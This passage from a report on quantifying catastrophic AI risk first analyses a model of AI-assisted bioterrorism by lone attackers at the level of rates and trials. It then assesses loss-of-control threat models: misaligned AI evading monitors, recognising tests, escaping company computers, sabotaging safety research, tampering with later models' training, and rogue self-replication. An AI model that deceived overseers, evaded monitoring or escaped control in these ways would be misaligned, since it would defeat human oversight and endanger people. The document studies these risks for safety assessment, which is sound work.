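(The report's summary tables label operational success as the share who "would still be caught or stopped", but the calculation treats it as the share who succeed.)

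For science graduates without AI, the calculation is

20 million × 0.01 × 0.26 × 0.03 per million = 0.0016 attacks a year

The three groups together make 0.0081 attacks a year without AI and 0.057 with it. Righetti puts the chance of an epidemic at 20% and the average toll at 2.5 million deaths, so

Without AI: 0.0081 × 0.20 = 0.16% a year, and 0.16% × 2.5 million = 4,000 deaths a year

With AI: 0.057 × 0.20 = 1.1% a year, and 1.1% × 2.5 million = 28,000 deaths a year

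Righetti's simulation gives nearly the same probabilities, 0.15% a year without AI (90% range 0.02% to 1.4%) and 1.0% with it (0.15% to 13%). But its figures for deaths are only half as large, at 2,000 a year without AI (146 to 35,000) and 14,000 with it (1,200 to 305,000). These figures are medians of the simulated totals, although the report calls them expected deaths, and the median lies well below the mean when the tail is heavy. If the totals are roughly log-normal, the means are about four times the medians, and AI adds around 50,000 expected deaths a year instead of 12,000. Righetti values the 12,000 deaths at about $100 billion and concludes that the scenario meets OpenAI's definition of severe harm, which it would do by a wider margin if the means were used.

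In a worse scenario, AI also helps attackers find a more dangerous virus. The chance of an epidemic then rises to 1.3% a year and the median toll to 52,000 deaths a year.

### Which term moves the result most

The rise in science graduates' laboratory success from 1% to 11%, which the trial would measure, accounts for only about a third of the increase in attacks. Alone, it would make attacks 2.9 times as frequent, not seven times. The rest comes from Righetti's assumptions that AI would also help the other two groups and would double the willingness of everyone without a doctorate. The panel's rating of attack plans has no effect on the numbers. Righetti left operational success unchanged, assuming that AI's help would roughly cancel out the lower ability of the additional people who reach that stage.

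Willingness is the most important term for the probability of an epidemic. Its range is a hundredfold for biology PhDs and for science graduates, compared with tenfold or less for the number of people and fourfold for the chance of an epidemic. Deaths per epidemic also has a hundredfold range, but it affects only the toll. The effect of a tenfold error in willingness depends on which group it concerns:

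| Willingness is ten times higher for | Epidemic risk without AI multiplies by | Epidemic risk with AI multiplies by |
|---|---|---|
| Biology PhDs | 7.7 | 2.9 |
| Science graduates | 2.7 | 6.4 |
| Everyone else | 1.6 | 2.6 |
| All three groups | 10 | 10 |

AI shifts most of the risk from the few people with doctorates to science graduates, so an analyst needs to know more about a group that hardly mattered before. If the estimate of willingness is wrong by a factor of ten for everyone, the risk with AI could be 0.1% or 11% a year, but the sevenfold increase stays the same because the error affects both scenarios equally. The model is therefore more reliable for estimating how much AI multiplies the risk than for estimating the risk itself.

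The access formula from Step 4 can account for safeguards. If they keep four out of five would-be attackers from using the dangerous capability, the risk is 0.2 × 1.1% + 0.8 × 0.16%, or about 0.35% a year. That removes most of the increase, but the four-out-of-five figure is invented.

### Other people's estimates

Six subject-matter experts and five superforecasters (people with strong forecasting records) reviewed Righetti's model and entered their own numbers. Their median estimate of the annual risk was 0.1% without AI and 0.6% with it, and their median estimate of deaths was 2,000 a year without AI and 8,000 with it. The experts expected AI to increase the number of capable people to 350,000, about a third of Righetti's 981,000. The reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's estimates and reasoning before they answered, so their numbers support the model less than independent estimates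 would.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a larger survey of 46 experts and 22 forecasters, who had not seen Righetti's figures. According to *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, the institute asked them to estimate the risk of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths in 2028, and how various AI capabilities and safeguards would change it. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* reports that the median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI gained several capabilities, including matching a top team of virologists on a test of laboratory troubleshooting.

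The survey's fivefold increase is close to Righetti's sevenfold one, but the survey covers attacks with a higher death toll and includes attackers of every kind. The two estimates are also not fully independent, because Righetti used survey answers as evidence for several terms.

OpenAI's o3 model matched the virologists in April 2025, although most participants hadn't expected this until after 2030. That alone shouldn't move the estimate to 1.5%, because that figure also depended on other capabilities. But it raises the question of whether a model that does well on such a test can help a beginner in a laboratory.

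### Trials with beginners

The largest public trial of this kind took place in the summer of 2025. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks that together modelled the process of making a virus. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and leading AI models without safety filters, and 76 to use the internet alone. Nobody taught the participants how to do the tasks.

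Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) completed the three core tasks. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +7 percentage points, so the effect of mid-2025 models was probably below Righetti's ten-point threshold, at least over eight weeks. With so few completions, the trial could have missed a smaller effect. The AI group did better on four of the five tasks and generally got further through the steps. The researchers pooled the results in a statistical model and estimated that AI made people 1.3 times as likely to complete the core tasks (95% range 0.69 to 2.35) and 1.4 times as likely to complete a typical single task (0.74 to 2.62).

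These results bear on the laboratory success rates of science graduates and everyone else. Multiplying both rates by 1.3 and changing nothing else raises the risk of an epidemic from 0.16% to 0.18% a year, or to 0.22% at the upper end of the range. The trial's own success rates don't belong in the model, because participants had a fully equipped laboratory, materials and a fixed schedule. Even without AI, 6.6% of them succeeded, compared with Righetti's 1% for science graduates. Righetti assumes that only about a third of attackers who put in one month of work would continue for three.

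Computer-based tests gave a very different result. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested beginners on eight sets of questions and computer tasks. Ten people without a science background did the written and multiple-choice sets, and 47 with a science background and programming experience did the rest. Beginners with AI outperformed beginners with only the internet, and even outperformed experts. The tests measured the knowledge and planning that laboratory success requires, but not the ability to do the physical work. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, similarly notes that o3 beat 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but that it was unclear how much this would help a beginner.

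The trial also tested the judgement that goes into these risk models. For *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 forecasters to predict the trial's results. The median predictions were 12% success without AI and 27% with it. Superforecasters came closest, with 8% and 16%, while virologists predicted 30% and 40%.

The same people estimated the risk of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or cause at least $1 trillion in damage. After they learned the results, their median estimate fell only from 0.3% to 0.2%. They put the risk at 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found 25% success with AI and 5% without. Righetti's model gives a similar result, with the risk doubling when laboratory success is multiplied by five for everyone without a doctorate. This agreement is some evidence that a large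 change in beginners' skill would cause a smaller change in total risk. But the middle half of the original risk forecasts ranged from 0.005% to 1%, a factor of 200.

CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (2026) reports that Anthropic blocked scientists whose use of its models could have supported weapons development. The report is relevant to whether experts are willing to develop biological weapons, but it doesn't provide a rate or establish what the scientists intended.

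GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* describes another change since the trial. AI agents can increasingly run specialised biological design software by themselves, which could let more people use it and let experts test far more designs. This change affects laboratory success and, in Righetti's worse scenario, the chance and size of an epidemic. A trial in which beginners make a known virus would not measure this change.

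### What the lack of attacks shows

Murray and colleagues note that the absence of recent biological attacks sets an upper bound on the risk, but the bound is loose. By the rule of three from Step 3, thirty years without a deliberate epidemic are compatible with a risk of up to 10% a year. The chance of thirty such years is 96% under Righetti's estimate without AI and 74% under the estimate with AI, so we can't tell the two apart from the record. Ruling out a risk of 1% a year would take about 300 years without an epidemic. The bound also applies only to the technology of those years, and it doesn't limit how many people an epidemic would kill.

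Records of attempts are a little more informative. Righetti counts about two past cases in which a science graduate might have chosen a virus that causes epidemics, which works out to 0.01 per million people a year. A comparison with attempts to assassinate American presidents gives 0.1, and the model uses 0.03. Some attempts never become public. For one kind of attack, some specialists thought the true number of people who intended it was more than 30 times the number of public incidents.

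People may also have avoided such attacks because they were too difficult, in which case attempts could become more common once AI makes them easier. Computer worms offer a precedent. In GovAI's worm report, Halstead and Righetti note that individual hackers regularly released worms between 1998 and 2005, before better security made this much harder. In 2017 somebody leaked powerful hacking tools developed by the US National Security Agency, and attackers used them in two major worms within two months. This is direct evidence that some people will attack once they are able to. There is no comparable evidence for epidemics, and willingness to damage computers is poor evidence of willingness to kill.

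The worm model's three main terms are how many actors are capable, how willing they are, and how much damage they would cause. Its inputs come from past worms and a survey with 17 to 21 respondents per round. If AI enabled a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop tools like the leaked ones, expected damage from the first major worm would rise by roughly $1 billion to $10 billion a year. The median estimate of the chance of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. The uncertainty is still large, but past worms provide a scale for the damage. The two in 2017 caused about $1 billion and $10 billion.

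### Skill, intent and choice

Many people who doubt that AI adds much biological risk point to tacit skill, which people acquire only through practice. The trial seems to support them, since AI that did very well on written tests hardly helped beginners finish. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025) argues that safety assessments rely too heavily on tacit skill as a barrier, citing a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical work to build a bomb. *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) also warns against treating lack of laboratory experience as a security measure.

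The best evidence on this point comes from the trial's chat records. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) found that the models had often given wrong advice, and that models from 2026 were more accurate. Newer models may already have removed much of the barrier if bad advice held the participants back, but better models will help only slowly if the problem was lack of practice. Both probably played a part, and repeating the trial with current models would help separate them. The 0.18% estimate describes the AI of mid-2025 and is probably too low for today's.

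Another objection is that very few people want to cause an epidemic, however capable they are. Most terrorists don't try to kill as many people as possible, and a disease that spreads could kill their own supporters. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* observes that the risk depends on whom AI tools help most, and that a typical American mass shooter has no particular expertise. Righetti agrees that the motive is exceptionally rare, and the model already assumes fewer than one willing person per million, even among biologists. So the objection could greatly lower the estimated risk, but it doesn't show that AI has no effect on it.

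Attackers also choose their methods, which was the central problem in the dispute over the 2006 bioterrorism assessment. Someone who expects a year of work and a 1% chance of success is less likely to start than someone who expects three months of work and a 20% chance. Righetti allows for this by doubling willingness for everyone without a doctorate. If AI made those groups ten times as willing, the risk of an epidemic would be about 4.7% a year. AI might also make simpler attacks easier, and some people would choose those. Righetti suggests linking willingness to the chance of success in a separate model, but nobody has data on how strong the link is.

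### The grades

| | Loss event | Steps | Rate or probability | Measurement | Harm | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epidemic started by a lone attacker | Survives | Survives | Survives in part | Survives | Survives | Survives in part |
| Any human-caused epidemic | Survives in part | Fails | Survives in part | Survives in part | Survives | Fails |
| Data-damaging computer worm | Survives | Survives | Survives in part | Survives | Survives | Survives in part |

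Righetti's model does well because each step can fail and a laboratory trial can change the estimate for one of them. Its rate depends on people's willingness to attack, which no test of an AI system can measure. Intelligence agencies may have better evidence on that willingness than researchers do.

The survey's question doesn't work as a threat model because it calls for a total without specifying a route, but the answers are still useful for checking models that do specify one. The events could also be hard to count, because the category includes laboratory accidents and experts may disagree about where an epidemic came from.

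Neither biological estimate supports a grade for attacks by states or well-funded groups. Righetti focused on lone beginners partly because such groups may already have the skills, so AI would make less difference to their ability to succeed. AI could still help them design something worse, but measuring that would require trials with experts.

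## Loss-of-control threat models put to the test

In a loss-of-control threat model, the attacker is the AI system itself, whereas in Righetti's model of biological attack, AI helps a person who already wants to do harm. Nobody has recorded a loss-of-control catastrophe, and an analyst must redefine FAIR's terms before estimating values for them.

### What the FAIR terms mean for a misaligned AI

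An AI system is misaligned if it pursues goals that its developers did not intend. Threat event frequency would be the number of times per year that such a system attempts something harmful, such as copying itself to a computer outside the developer's control. Thousands of copies of one model may be at work at the same time. Because the copies come from the same training, a harmful tendency in one is probably present in all of them, so it would be a mistake to count each as a separate attacker.

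Suppose, using invented figures, that there is a 1% chance that a model tends to attempt harm in one task out of 1,000. It does a million tasks a year, and 1% of attempts succeed. That gives an average of 10 attempts and 0.1 loss events a year, so an analyst who treats the attempts as independent gets a 9.5% chance of at least one loss event. The correct figure is about 1%, because in 99 cases out of 100 the model lacks the tendency and attempts nothing. In the remaining case it makes about 1,000 attempts, and at least one is almost certain to succeed.

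The attempts also stop if somebody notices them. Suppose monitors catch half of all attempts, and the developer withdraws the model after the first catch. What matters then is whether a success comes before a catch:

1% / (1% + 50%) = 2%

The overall risk falls from 1% to 0.02%. If the AI hides so well that monitors catch only 1% of attempts, the 2% becomes 50% and the overall risk is 0.5%. In this example, the risk depends heavily on the AI's ability to act unnoticed and hardly at all on the number of attempts.

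Susceptibility is unusual here because the developer defending against the AI system also built it, and can examine it, retrain it and test it thousands of times. But a system that recognises a test may behave better than it otherwise would. A misaligned model might be able to change its own score on Cybench, whereas a ransomware gang can't change a model's score. Developers may also use copies of a model to write security software or to monitor other copies, in which case the same flaw could both cause an attack and weaken the defence against it.

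Loss of control cannot happen without AI, so there is no baseline risk for an uplift factor to multiply. An analyst can instead compare the risk with and without a safeguard, or the risk from an old model and a new one. Loss magnitude could range from a week of spoiled research to human extinction. The worst outcomes can happen only once, so an analyst needs to estimate their probability over a set period rather than their frequency.

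### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, estimated such a probability for the period up to 2070. The report is about AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as hacking or scientific research. They also make and carry out plans, and they understand what they could gain from power over people. The argument has six premises, and each probability assumes that the earlier premises are true:

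| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than systems that would, but that still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use do seek power in this way, and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
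| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning that it drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity | 95% | 5.1% |

All six numbers are judgements, the first based on forecasts of AI progress and the others mostly on argument. For example, Carlsmith gives the fourth premise a 35% chance of being false partly because smaller failures would probably come first, and people might respond to them in time.

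Carlsmith treats the 5% as a lower bound and would add a percentage point or two, because a catastrophe of this type could happen without all six premises being true. Low and high estimates for the premises give totals from about 1% to 40%. In May 2022 Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%. The note announcing the change doesn't break the new figure down by premise, so readers can't tell which estimates changed.

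The fourth premise is probably the most useful to a risk analyst, because people could observe whether it came true. The estimates imply a 14% chance of trillion-dollar damage by 2070, over two and a half times the chance of the catastrophe itself. A trillion dollars is about six times the cost of Hurricane Katrina, but here it is a running total from many systems rather than a single loss event.

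The chain's estimate can also change without new evidence about alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the goals their developers intend. An analyst who decides that today's AI already satisfies the first two premises can divide the 5.1% estimate by 52%, which raises it to 9.9%.

### Why 0.1% a year is misleading

Most of the models in earlier sections give yearly figures, so an analyst may want to convert Carlsmith's estimate to match. There are about 49 years between the report and 2070. If the risk *p* is the same every year,

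1 − (1 − p)⁴⁹ = 5%

p = 1 − 0.95^(1/49) = 0.10% a year

The same calculation turns 10% from 2022 into about 0.22% a year.

The 0.1% annual figure is a correct average, but it doesn't describe the risk in any particular year. If systems of the kind Carlsmith describes arrive in 2040 and all the danger falls in the following ten years, the risk before 2040 is zero. Once the systems exist, the first premise is true, which raises the total risk from 5.1% to 7.9%. Spread over ten years, that is 0.82% a year, eight times the average. A government that prepared for a 0.1% risk every year would do far too little during those ten years.

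A constant rate also keeps the risk for the following year the same, however many safe years have passed. Much of Carlsmith's uncertainty, though, is about lasting facts, above all how hard alignment is. The harder it is, the higher the risk in every year. Ten safe years with powerful systems in wide use would therefore be a reason to lower the estimate, while ten safe years before anyone builds them would be only weak evidence.

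The 0.1% is also hard to compare with other estimates. Righetti's 0.16% a year for an epidemic without AI applies to one state of technology, whereas the 0.1% is an average over decades that may have little in common. The similarity of the two figures therefore doesn't show that the dangers are about equally urgent. A better approach is to give the probability by several dates, such as 2030, 2040 and 2070, and to state the assumptions about AI at that time behind each figure.

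### A fault tree with doubtful gates

Barrett and Baum (2016), in *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe*, modelled a narrower route, in which an AI improves itself until it is far more intelligent than people and takes control from them. Their fault tree joins six conditions with AND:

- Superintelligence from self-improvement is possible.
- People build an AI that can start the process.
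- Attempts to contain it fail.
- People fail to give it safe goals.
- It does not develop safe goals by itself.
- Nothing deters it from causing a catastrophe.

Barrett and Baum gave no probabilities because they thought many of the values too uncertain. They were also unsure about some of the tree's logic. In one part of the tree, developers can build four kinds of safety measure into the AI before it starts to improve itself. The diagram marks the gate for these measures "AND/OR?" because nobody knows whether one of them would be enough or all four are necessary.

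The choice can matter more than any of the probabilities. Suppose each measure fails 30% of the time, independently of the others. If any one measure is enough, the AI is unsafe only when all four fail:

0.3⁴ = 0.8%

If all four are necessary, a single failure makes it unsafe:

1 − 0.7⁴ = 76%

Baum, Barrett and Yampolskiy (2017), in *Modeling and Interpreting Expert Disagreement About Artificial Superintelligence*, later added numbers to the main tree. They took the published arguments of two people who disagree, Nick Bostrom and Ben Goertzel, and turned them into probabilities:

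| Condition | Bostrom's view | Goertzel's view |
|---|---|---|
| Containment fails | 60% | 50% |
| People fail to give the AI safe goals | 90% | 40% |
| The AI does not develop safe goals by itself | 95% | 50% |
| Product | 51% | 10% |

Bostrom argues that a weak AI might behave well until it is strong enough to take over. Goertzel expects it to give itself away before it learns to deceive people, which would make it easier to contain. Baum and colleagues based their percentages on their own reading of the two positions, not on measurements. They got about 25% when they weighted each argument by how plausible they found it, and 26% with equal weights.

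The paper sets the other three conditions to 100% for convenience and warns that the resulting 25% is likely too high, possibly by several orders of magnitude. If the chance that anyone builds an AI that can start the process were 10% instead, the total would be 2.5%. The estimate also doesn't specify a time period.

Another weakness of the 26% figure is that it averages the two views on each condition before multiplying. Someone who thinks Bostrom and Goertzel are equally likely to be right about everything should multiply each view's probabilities first and then average the two products, which gives 31%. This figure is higher because the pessimistic answers are correlated.

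The tree is more useful for thinking about safeguards. Strict isolation should make containment more likely to work, but an AI that has less contact with people may learn less about what they value. With the weighted estimates, containment fails 51% of the time and people fail to give the AI safe goals 55% of the time. If isolation changed these to 40% and 75%, their product would rise from 28% to 30%, and the safeguard would make a catastrophe slightly more likely.

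### What simulation adds to opinion

*A Model-based Approach to AI Existential Risk* describes a version of Carlsmith's argument built in Analytica, a program for drawing and calculating risk models. Users can enter their own probabilities and compare them with estimates that Carlsmith's employer, the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, requested from reviewers. They can also give weight to broader arguments that don't depend on Carlsmith's six premises.

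The reviewers' median estimate of the risk was 9.15%. A curve fitted to their answers suggests that about one expert in ten would put it above 17%, and one in twenty above 27%. All the inputs are judgements, as in Carlsmith's report.

The model can use a range in place of each probability and simulate the result. Widening the ranges around Carlsmith's estimates lowers the median from 5% to about 0.75% but hardly changes the mean. Froolow, a pseudonymous writer, had also found that the median falls and concluded that the risk was lower than it seemed, but decisions should be based on the mean.

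Uncertainty about the premises of a risk argument can change the median estimate without changing the mean. Suppose catastrophe requires two premises to be true, each with a probability of 50%, so the risk is 25%. If the analyst is instead unsure whether each probability should be 10% or 90%, the four equally likely products are 1%, 9%, 9% and 81%. Their median is 9%, but their mean is still 25%, so the added uncertainty has not made catastrophe less likely. The effect reverses if the argument is framed so that catastrophe happens unless people solve two problems, each with a 50% chance of being solved. The risk is then 75%, and the same uncertainty raises the median to 91% while the mean stays at 75%.

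The mean of the product changes if the probabilities are correlated. If both are 10% or both are 90%, with equal chance, the products are 1% and 81%, with a mean of 41%. The Analytica model draws the six probabilities independently, although a reviewer who is pessimistic about one premise may well be pessimistic about the others. Independent sampling probably helps explain why, on one of the article's fitted curves, half of all experts would put the risk below 1%, far below the real reviewers' median.

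Simulation can show how much experts disagree and which premise causes most of the disagreement, but it adds no evidence about whether any premise is true, no matter how many samples it draws from the experts' ranges.

### A bowtie to 2070

A June 2026 preprint uses simulation to report a much more precise answer. It puts the loss of human control over advanced AI at the center of a bowtie diagram. The left side shows six threats, including runaway self-improvement, deception, failed shutdown and deliberate misuse, each with two or three barriers that might stop it. The right side shows six consequences, from economic breakdown to extinction, with barriers of their own.

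The probabilities come from surveys, reports and papers, including Carlsmith's. For deception, the threat has a probability of 20% and its three barriers fail 60%, 50% and 45% of the time:

0.20 × 0.60 × 0.50 × 0.45 = 2.7%

The six threats add up to 12.4% by 2070. The simulation gives a median of 12.8%, with a 90% range of 11.3% to 14.4%.

The simulation's range is far too narrow for a subject on which experts disagree so widely. The simulation draws 23 inputs independently, so high values for some cancel low values for others. It even draws the failure rate of one barrier, techniques for aligning more capable AI, separately for each of three threats. Setting all 23 inputs to the low end of their ranges gives a total of 4.3%, and setting them all to the high end gives 30%. This wider range better reflects the uncertainty, because estimates in the literature could easily be too optimistic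 or too pessimistic throughout.

Many of the inputs are also only loosely connected to their sources. The preprint describes a number of them as inferred, with no direct quotation to support them. It cites Carlsmith for the claim that power-seeking AI resists shutdown about 65% of the time, but Carlsmith's two 65% figures are the probabilities that advanced systems become feasible and that they cause trillion-dollar damage. The preprint notes that its result agrees with expert estimates, but this is to be expected because expert estimates are among its inputs.

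The preprint makes a more serious mistake on the right-hand side. It reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10 and concludes that the outcome would usually be fairly mild even after people lost control. But the 1.85 has already been multiplied by the 12.8% chance of losing control. Dividing it by 12.8% gives the expected severity once control is lost, which is more than 14. This is off the scale because the method adds up the scores of six consequences. On the preprint's own inputs, the chance that a loss of control leads to human marginalisation, disempowerment or extinction is 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.50, or 23%.

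### Copies that pay for themselves

METR's rogue replication threat model, from 2024, is easier to break into steps. It concerns AI agents outside anyone's control that obtain money, use it to pay for computing, run more copies of themselves and avoid shutdown. An attempt succeeds if the copies can keep themselves going, which depends on a race:

copies next month = copies this month × (1 + growth) × (1 − share shut down)

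Suppose 1,000 copies of an AI earn enough to grow by 20% a month. If companies and police shut down 10% of them each month, there are about 6,300 after two years, but if they shut down 20%, there are about 375. A fairly small change in the defenders' success rate determines whether the population grows or dies out, so a single fixed probability of success would hide the most important part of the model.

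Researchers can measure some of the risk from self-replicating AI agents by testing whether a model can complete the necessary tasks in a controlled setting. They have to judge, instead of measure, how agents would end up outside anyone's control, how quickly defenders would find them, and what the copies would do next. The harm depends on what the copies do, since a large population of agents that only earns money to keep running is a much smaller problem than one that attacks infrastructure.

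METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examines the related danger that AI agents might run without permission inside AI companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot assessment. An unauthorised deployment inside one company is a better loss event than "loss of control", because two investigators with the same computer records could probably agree whether it had happened.

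### How developers argue the point

Developers mostly assess this risk qualitatively. In *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) judged the risk from the company's summer 2025 models to be "very low, but not fully negligible". *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), an outside commentary, notes that the company's rating had risen from "very low" to "low" by August 2026.

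The August document, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), comes closer to a risk model than a capability threshold does. It lists eight pathways, which include sabotaging safety research, tampering with the training of later models and escaping from the company's computers. It then divides misalignment into types and considers, roughly, how likely each type is, how much harm it would cause and whether people would prevent that harm:

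| Type of misalignment | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|
| Already known | Expected harm is low, and people are likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Unknown, severe and present in most situations | Very unlikely, but people are only somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe |
| Unknown, severe and limited to certain situations | Expected harm is low, and people are likely to prevent a catastrophe |

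Much of the argument depends on the claim that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to get around oversight without leaving evidence. If that is true, a misaligned model would probably make several attempts, monitors would catch at least one, and the company could respond. The example at the start of the section also depended on whether a model succeeded before it was caught, and better hiding raised the risk by a factor of 25. Anthropic says in the report's limitations that the models may have stronger covert capabilities, and may recognise tests more often, than it believes.

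Risk estimates expressed in words are hard to multiply. One reader might take "very unlikely" to mean 0.1% and "somewhat likely to be mitigated" to mean 80%, which leaves a risk of 0.02%. Another might read them as 1% and 60%, which leaves 0.4%, twenty times as much. Both readers could agree with every sentence of the report and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable.

METR reviewed this part of the report in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less credit to safeguards and alignment training, and called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Their review relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed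 or redacted the review, but it removed nothing.

Part of Anthropic's argument for a low rating is that its models are not yet capable enough to get every step of a catastrophic plan right. Few attempts would therefore succeed, but better models would raise the success rate. In the earlier example, raising it from 1% to 10% while monitors still catch half of all attempts increases the chance that an attempt succeeds before one is caught from 2% to 17%. A rating that depends on limited capability therefore needs frequent review and might not last as long as one that depended on proven safeguards.

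The margin shows signs of shrinking. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published in November, METR agreed with Anthropic that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automating AI research.

SaferAI, whose researchers built the nine cyber models, has not extended their method to loss of control. In a public discussion of their work, the researchers said they were pursuing "a very different approach that is more qualitative in nature" for this risk. That choice seems reasonable because a model of superintelligence can't draw on victim counts or on benchmarks linked to its steps, both of which were available for the ransomware model.

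### How the models score

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a paper from a workshop, notes that existing analyses of catastrophic AI risk are hard to use directly for setting risk thresholds or deciding which safeguards come first. The five questions show where each model falls short:

| | Loss event | Steps | Rate or probability | Measurement | Harm | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
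| Carlsmith's premises and the Analytica model | Survives in part | Survives | Survives in part | Survives in part | Survives in part | Survives in part |
| Barrett and Baum's tree, with the 2017 numbers | Survives | Survives in part | Fails | Survives in part | Fails | Survives in part |
| June 2026 bowtie | Fails | Survives in part | Survives in part | Survives in part | Fails | Fails |
| Rogue replication | Survives | Survives | Survives in part | Survives | Survives in part | Survives in part |
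| Anthropic's eight pathways | Survives in part | Survives | Fails | Survives in part | Fails | Survives in part |

Carlsmith's argument has clear steps, and trillion-dollar damage would be fairly easy to recognise. Permanent disempowerment would be harder to recognise, because nobody could confirm at the time that it was permanent. The fault tree's numbers have no time period, and Barrett and Baum deliberately left "major global catastrophe" undefined.

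The bowtie fails because two people could disagree for years about whether humanity had lost control, and because its severity scores have no unit. It is the only threat model in the table that fails, although its result is the most precise. Anthropic's report has better evidence than the other threat models, including tests and monitoring of real systems, but it gives neither a probability nor an amount of harm. Some of its pathways also lack a clear loss event. Investigators could date an AI model's escape from the company's computers, but a model that quietly puts less effort into safety research may never do anything they could count.

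Rogue replication is the loss-of-control threat model best suited to quantitative analysis, because somebody could count the copies and researchers can test several of the steps involved. An analyst who wants to quantify loss of control should probably start with that or with unauthorised deployments inside a company, and report the probability of extinction separately as a judgement.

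## Step 7: Test whether the number deserves trust

An analyst can follow all six steps and still get a number that is badly wrong. Nobody can check the forecast of a rare catastrophe by waiting for it, so a reviewer has to rely on indirect evidence. For example, psychologists have tested whether splitting a question into parts improves people's answers, and the nuclear industry has compared fifty years of risk models with real accidents. A reviewer also has to allow for the chance that the model is wrong.

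### Does splitting a question help?

The procedure assumes that people judge the parts of a risk better than the total. Most experiments on this have used quantities from almanacs. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994), in *Judgmental Decomposition*, gave 280 people ten such problems. Some people estimated the answer directly, while others estimated its components, which the researchers then multiplied. The error ratio is the larger of the estimate and the true value divided by the smaller, so a ratio of 10 means the estimate was ten times too high or too low.

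| Quantity (true value) | Error ratio, direct | Error ratio, split |
|---|---|---|
| World wheat harvest in bushels (4.2 billion) | 46 | 6.9 |
| Pairs of men's trousers made a year (124 million) | 17 | 10 |
| Car accidents a year (24.1 million) | 93 | 1.9 |
| Pairs of athletic shoes made a year (23.4 million) | 20 | 16 |
| Circulation of *TV Guide* (16.9 million) | 7.8 | 11 |
| Area of the United States in square miles (3.5 million) | 34 | 1.7 |
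| Bank failures in one year (4,004) | 10 | 20 |
| Argentine immigrants a year (2,800) | 4.9 | 47 |
| US presidents (41) | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin in inches (3.71) | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Splitting improved the estimates for five of the six numbers in the millions or above and worsened them for three of the four smaller ones. MacGregor and Armstrong report a roughly 20-fold gain on the large numbers, but they calculated it by subtracting one ratio from the other. Dividing the ratios gives a typical gain of about fourfold on the large numbers and a typical loss of about 1.5-fold on the small ones.

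They also reanalysed two earlier experiments. Splitting cut the typical error ratio on large, uncertain quantities from 18 to 5.7 in a 1975 experiment by Armstrong and colleagues, and from 99 to 3 in a 1988 experiment by MacGregor and colleagues. But it raised the ratio from 1.8 to 2.3 on five smaller quantities in the 1988 experiment.

Splitting works only if the parts are easier to estimate than the whole. In the immigration problem, people disagreed about each part as much as about the total, and their errors compounded. MacGregor's later review, *Decomposition for Judgmental Forecasting and Estimation*, warns that multiplication is especially sensitive to correlated errors of this kind. The yearly damage from AI-assisted ransomware is a large and unfamiliar number, which is a reason to split it. But the number of gangs that a better model would create may be no easier to estimate than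 the damage.

Other results are mixed. *Divide and conquer* (Henrion, Fischer and Mullin, 1993) found that splitting had no significant effect on accuracy or on how well people's ranges matched reality, whether the researchers or the participants chose the parts. People did go from tending to guess too low to tending to guess too high. *Golden Rule of Forecasting* (Armstrong, Green and Graefe, 2015), a review of forecasting methods, counts 17 comparisons and reports that splitting reduced error by an average of 35% in the nine with usable figures.

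Almanac quantities are a poor guide to the probabilities in an attack chain, though. The closest test is *Conditioned assessment of subjective probabilities* (Kleinmuntz, Fennema and Peecher, 1996). Business students answered 32 general-knowledge questions, either directly or by giving probabilities that depended on a related event, which the researchers then combined. The combined answers were more accurate and changed less when the students repeated the questionnaire. One reason was that combining made the answers less extreme. Multiplying the steps of a long chain makes the answer more extreme by pushing it towards zero, so the result supports SaferAI's method less than it seems to.

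The blog post *There is Little Evidence on Question Decomposition* concludes that hardly anyone has tested multiplying yes-or-no probabilities. It quotes a 2006 review by Lawrence and colleagues, who warned that splitting a question can reduce accuracy if the parts are less familiar than the whole or if the number of questions tires people out. Fatigue is a concern for an expert who has to give 50 estimates twice.

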